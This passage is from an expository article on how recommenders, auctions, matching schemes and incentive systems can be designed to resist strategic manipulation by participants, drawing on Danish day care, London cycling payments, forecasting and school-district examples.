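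To limit the loss of accuracy, the algorithm divides the days into blocks and adds noise to the total for each block. To get the total for the first 14 days, for example, it combines the noisy totals for days 1 to 8, 9 to 12, and 13 to 14. Each bid belongs to only a few blocks, so the algorithm needs much less noise than if it had to hide the bid separately in each day's running total.

Bidders may still lie, but never by more than 2α. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the proof requires an ε of 0.000025. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the seller needs around 100,000 sales before it can guarantee an average loss of about 0.1 per sale. A website can reach that number quickly, but a school district would take far longer.

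Privacy alone is also not enough, because its definition compares datasets that differ in one entry. If today's bid changes tomorrow's price, tomorrow's bidder may bid differently, and soon many entries differ. Huang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that bidders see only the results of their own rounds, so one person's bid can influence the others only through the noisy prices.

A school's results, however, are usually public. If school A neglects a pupil, school B may notice and respond directly, and families may hear about it too. Noise in the recommender does not limit these effects. Hiding the results would help, but parents would lose information they can now check for themselves.

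### Waiting before using results

A system can also delay its use of new data. Each extra round of delay multiplies the discounted value of a given gain by β. At β = 0.8, a school that gives up 15 now needs an improvement of more than 18.75 to make up for it if the improvement comes next year, and more than 57 if it comes in six years.

Deterring small attacks requires much longer delays because the attacker gives up so little. In the two-school model at β = 0.9, a permanent full attack yields no net gain if the recommender runs five rounds behind, but a permanent attack at level 0.1 would still yield one at 20 rounds.

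Delay does not deter users who care only about where their recommendations eventually settle, like those in Cen and colleagues' 2023 model. On an app, a delay of a few days may not deter even users who discount future recommendations. The delay would have to be long enough to matter to the user, however many recommendations she sees in that time.

Amin and colleagues combine delay with periods in which the system doesn't learn. Their algorithm first offers each price several times as a test. It then charges the most successful price for a long period and ignores the buyer's answers, so she has a reason to lie only during the tests. The seller runs more tests than an accurate estimate would require, so that she has to turn down more good offers to mislead it.

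A district could copy this by using results from only one year in five. That would protect pupils in the other four years but give schools a stronger reason to neglect pupils in the year that counted, because its results would shape several intakes. Families would also get older information, and a new school might wait years for its first record.

### Does a bigger market help?

Whether a single participant's influence disappears in a large market depends on what kind of history the system uses, as research on day care shows.

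Danish towns assign young children to public day care centres every month. A child can keep her current place or move to another centre, so each assignment affects who has priority in the next. *The Day Care Assignment* (Kennes, Monte and Tumennasan, 2014) proves that no mechanism is both stable and strategy-proof under such rules. Stability here means that no child misses out on a place she would prefer while it stands empty or goes to a child with lower priority.

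Kennes, Monte and Tumennasan (2019) give a simple example of the problem in *Strategic Performance of Deferred Acceptance in Dynamic Matching Problems*. Three centres, Elm, Fir and Oak, have one place each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's preferences | Elm | Fir | Oak |
| Bob's preferences | Oak | Elm | Fir |
| Chris's preferences | Oak | Elm | Fir |
| Priority at Elm | Chris | Ana | Bob |
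| Priority at Fir | Ana | Chris | Bob |
| Priority at Oak | Ana | Chris | Bob |

Ana and Bob start in the first year and Chris in the second. In the first year, an older child, David, has the place at Elm. Ana would rather spend a year at Oak and then a year at Elm than both years at Fir.

The town runs deferred acceptance each year. If everyone is honest, Ana gets Fir and Bob gets Oak in the first year. In the second year Bob keeps Oak, so Chris turns to Elm, where he has priority over Ana. She stays at Fir.

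Now suppose Ana ranks Oak above Fir in the first year. She gets Oak, and Bob goes to Fir. In the second year she applies to Elm. Bob no longer has a place at Oak to keep, so Chris gets into Oak ahead of him and never applies to Elm. Ana therefore gets Elm.

This shows only that deferred acceptance rewards a lie. The 2014 proof uses a slightly larger example in which each set of reports allows only one stable assignment, so every stable mechanism must choose that assignment and reward the same lie.

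Ana misreports her preferences, whereas a neglectful school treats a match badly without lying. But both accept a worse result now to get a better one later. Kennes and colleagues prove that under deferred acceptance, a child who gains by lying never gets a better first-year place than she would have had by being honest.

Kennes and colleagues suggest an alternative in which the town puts each year's new children in an order. Each child in turn picks a place for her first year and one for her second from those still free. This is strategy-proof, and no reassignment could help one child without hurting another. But it ignores priorities, which in Aarhus favour children with disabilities and then those with a sibling at the centre.

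The last child to choose is better off than she would be in a one-year market. If 100 children start each year and there are 200 places, she may have only one option for her first year but has 101 for her second.

In large markets, whether children can gain by lying under deferred acceptance depends on the priority rule. If the only link between years is that children can keep their places, the share who could gain approaches zero as the market grows, because one child can no longer change who gets in elsewhere. Under a simplified version of Denmark's rules, a child who stays at home in her first year also moves ahead of most others in her second. She can exploit this in a market of any size, because staying at home changes her own priority.

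Kennes and colleagues simulated markets with 100 centres and checked how often a given child could gain by misreporting.

| What raises a child's priority | One place per centre | 20 places per centre |
|---|---|---|
| Already having a place at the centre | 0.99% | 0.08% |
| Already having a place, or having stayed at home | 31.4% | 37.73% |

A recommender that keeps a separate record for each school is more like the Danish rule. A school can lower its own ranking however many rivals it has. A noisy recommender would benefit from more pupils in each school's average, but not from more schools.

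The advantage of staying at home exists to help families who have had to wait without any place. Towns could remove it, but those families would be worse off.

### Paying for the effect on others

A system can also charge participants for the harm they do to each other. *The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (2010), by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Juuso Välimäki, extends this idea from a single auction to repeated markets. In each round, a participant pays for the losses its presence causes the others, both now and later. Its interest then matches the total interest of all participants, so it does best to report honestly even if it cares a lot about future rounds.

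The mechanism deals with reports, but the same kind of charge could apply to neglect. In the two-school model at β = 0.9, school A loses 0.025 from a single attack at level 0.1 and later gains about 0.52, all of it taken from school B. If A had to pay for B's loss, the charge would cancel the later gain and leave A down 0.025.

The district would need to know how much each kind of pupil is worth to each school. It also couldn't give A's payment to B, because B would then have a reason to exaggerate its losses. The money would have to go elsewhere, which might leave both schools with less to spend on pupils. Many of these markets also have no prices, because people object to having them.

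Whether payments of this kind are suitable also depends on the designer's aim, because they align a participant's interest with the sum of everyone's payoffs. Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* that a government trying to cut emissions has a different aim, so the standard payments don't fit.

In some systems, the reward can be influence instead of money. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020), by Rupert Freeman, David Pennock and colleagues, considers forecasters who want influence over a system that gives more weight to those with better records. Under common learning rules, this weighting can tempt them to distort their forecasts.

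The paper's solution is to change each forecaster's weight in proportion to a score that rewards honesty. One such score uses the squared error. Someone who thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of rain expects a squared error of 0.21 if she forecasts 70 per cent, and 0.3 if she says rain is certain. Her honest forecast therefore gives her the most weight, on average, in the next round.

In tests on forecasts collected by the website FiveThirtyEight, the paper's algorithms predicted about as well as standard ones, so keeping forecasters honest reduced accuracy only a little. The paper guarantees both honesty and accuracy only when forecasters look just one round ahead. For those who look further, it offers an algorithm that keeps them honest, but the evidence that this algorithm learns well is only experimental.

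The method works for weather forecasts because a forecaster can't affect the weather. A school, however, helps produce the result that the system scores, and it may want a low score with some pupils. If good scores gave the school more influence over those pupils' choices, it would end up with more of the pupils it is trying to avoid.

### When pretending takes effort

Araldo and colleagues study a system that learns only from what people do, so anyone who wants to pass as someone else has to behave like that person. Much research on manipulation assumes instead that people can claim to be someone else.

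A city could pay people to cycle, using their past trips to identify who needs the most persuasion and offering those people the most. Researchers used data on travel in London to estimate three types of traveller. The best payment per trip was nothing for people who prefer cycling, 10 pence for those who prefer public transport and 90 pence for those who prefer to drive. A keen cyclist could try to get 90 pence by behaving like a driver, but she would have to give up many of the rides she enjoys.

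The paper limits her gain in the same way as the influence bound, by multiplying the range of her possible payoffs by how far she can shift the probabilities of later offers. That shift is small at first, because the city learns slowly from choices that are partly random. Pretending can't pay in any round t that satisfies

t < 1 + (2/I) × (C/R)²

C is the least she loses in a round by pretending, R is the range of payoffs, and I measures how clearly one choice distinguishes the two types. If C is half of R and I is 0.1, she can't gain in the first five rounds. If the types are harder to tell apart and I is 0.01, she can't gain in the first 50.

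In simulations with the London data, people lost more by pretending than they gained. If the city had believed whatever people claimed, a cyclist would have gained by lying. But because the city learns slowly, it makes the wrong offers to honest people for longer, so it gets fewer of them to cycle or pays more than it needs to.

The paper also assumes that people choose one type and imitate it throughout. A more careful cyclist might pretend only until the city had classified her, then start cycling again and collect the higher payments. The formula protects against pretending only for a certain number of rounds, although pretending doesn't necessarily become profitable after that.

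Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, limit the manipulation itself. A leader repeatedly sets incentives for a follower and has to infer his preferences from noisy observations of his actions. The follower's budget for the whole period caps the sum of his squared departures from what would be best for him in each round.

If the follower doesn't manipulate, the leader's total loss from having to learn grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Manipulation makes this loss grow in proportion to the follower's budget once the budget exceeds that logarithm. Over 10,000 rounds, the logarithm is about 9, so a budget of 1,000 would matter far more. No learning rule can improve on this rate in the worst case, but the leader can achieve it with a form of averaging that doesn't require knowing the budget.

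A little manipulation can help her if she learns badly. In one example, the follower's true type is 1, but her rule produces an average estimate of 0.462. He wants her to believe that it is 3. With a small budget, he can raise the estimate to 0.476, which is closer to the truth. Her average loss per round falls only slightly, from 0.1461 to 0.1457, and with a larger budget it rises to 0.1546. She would do better to fix her rule.

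These results help a designer only if something limits manipulation, such as people's patience, the effort involved or inspections. In the two-school model, even a tiny budget would allow a profitable attack.

### Inspections and other proposals

The audits that Ionescu and colleagues suggest would increase what a school loses through neglect instead of reducing what it gains later. In the earlier example with support staff, a school loses 15 through neglect and gains 17.5, so an expected penalty of more than 2.5 would deter neglect. If inspectors detected one case in ten, a penalty of just over 25 would be enough.

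Inspectors might also punish a school, such as the thrifty school, that had a good reason for a poor result. Inspections may work best alongside a noisy recommender, because the noise reduces the gain from small attacks and inspectors are more likely to notice large ones.

Ionescu and colleagues' other suggestions have drawbacks too. Paying schools that take less-wanted pupils requires money, and letting schools express their preferences would let them openly turn away expensive pupils.

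They have not tried any of these measures in a real market. A district could start with the payments, which don't require it to change the recommender or make its advice less accurate. It could introduce them in some areas first and check whether expensive pupils' results improved there at schools with more applicants than places.
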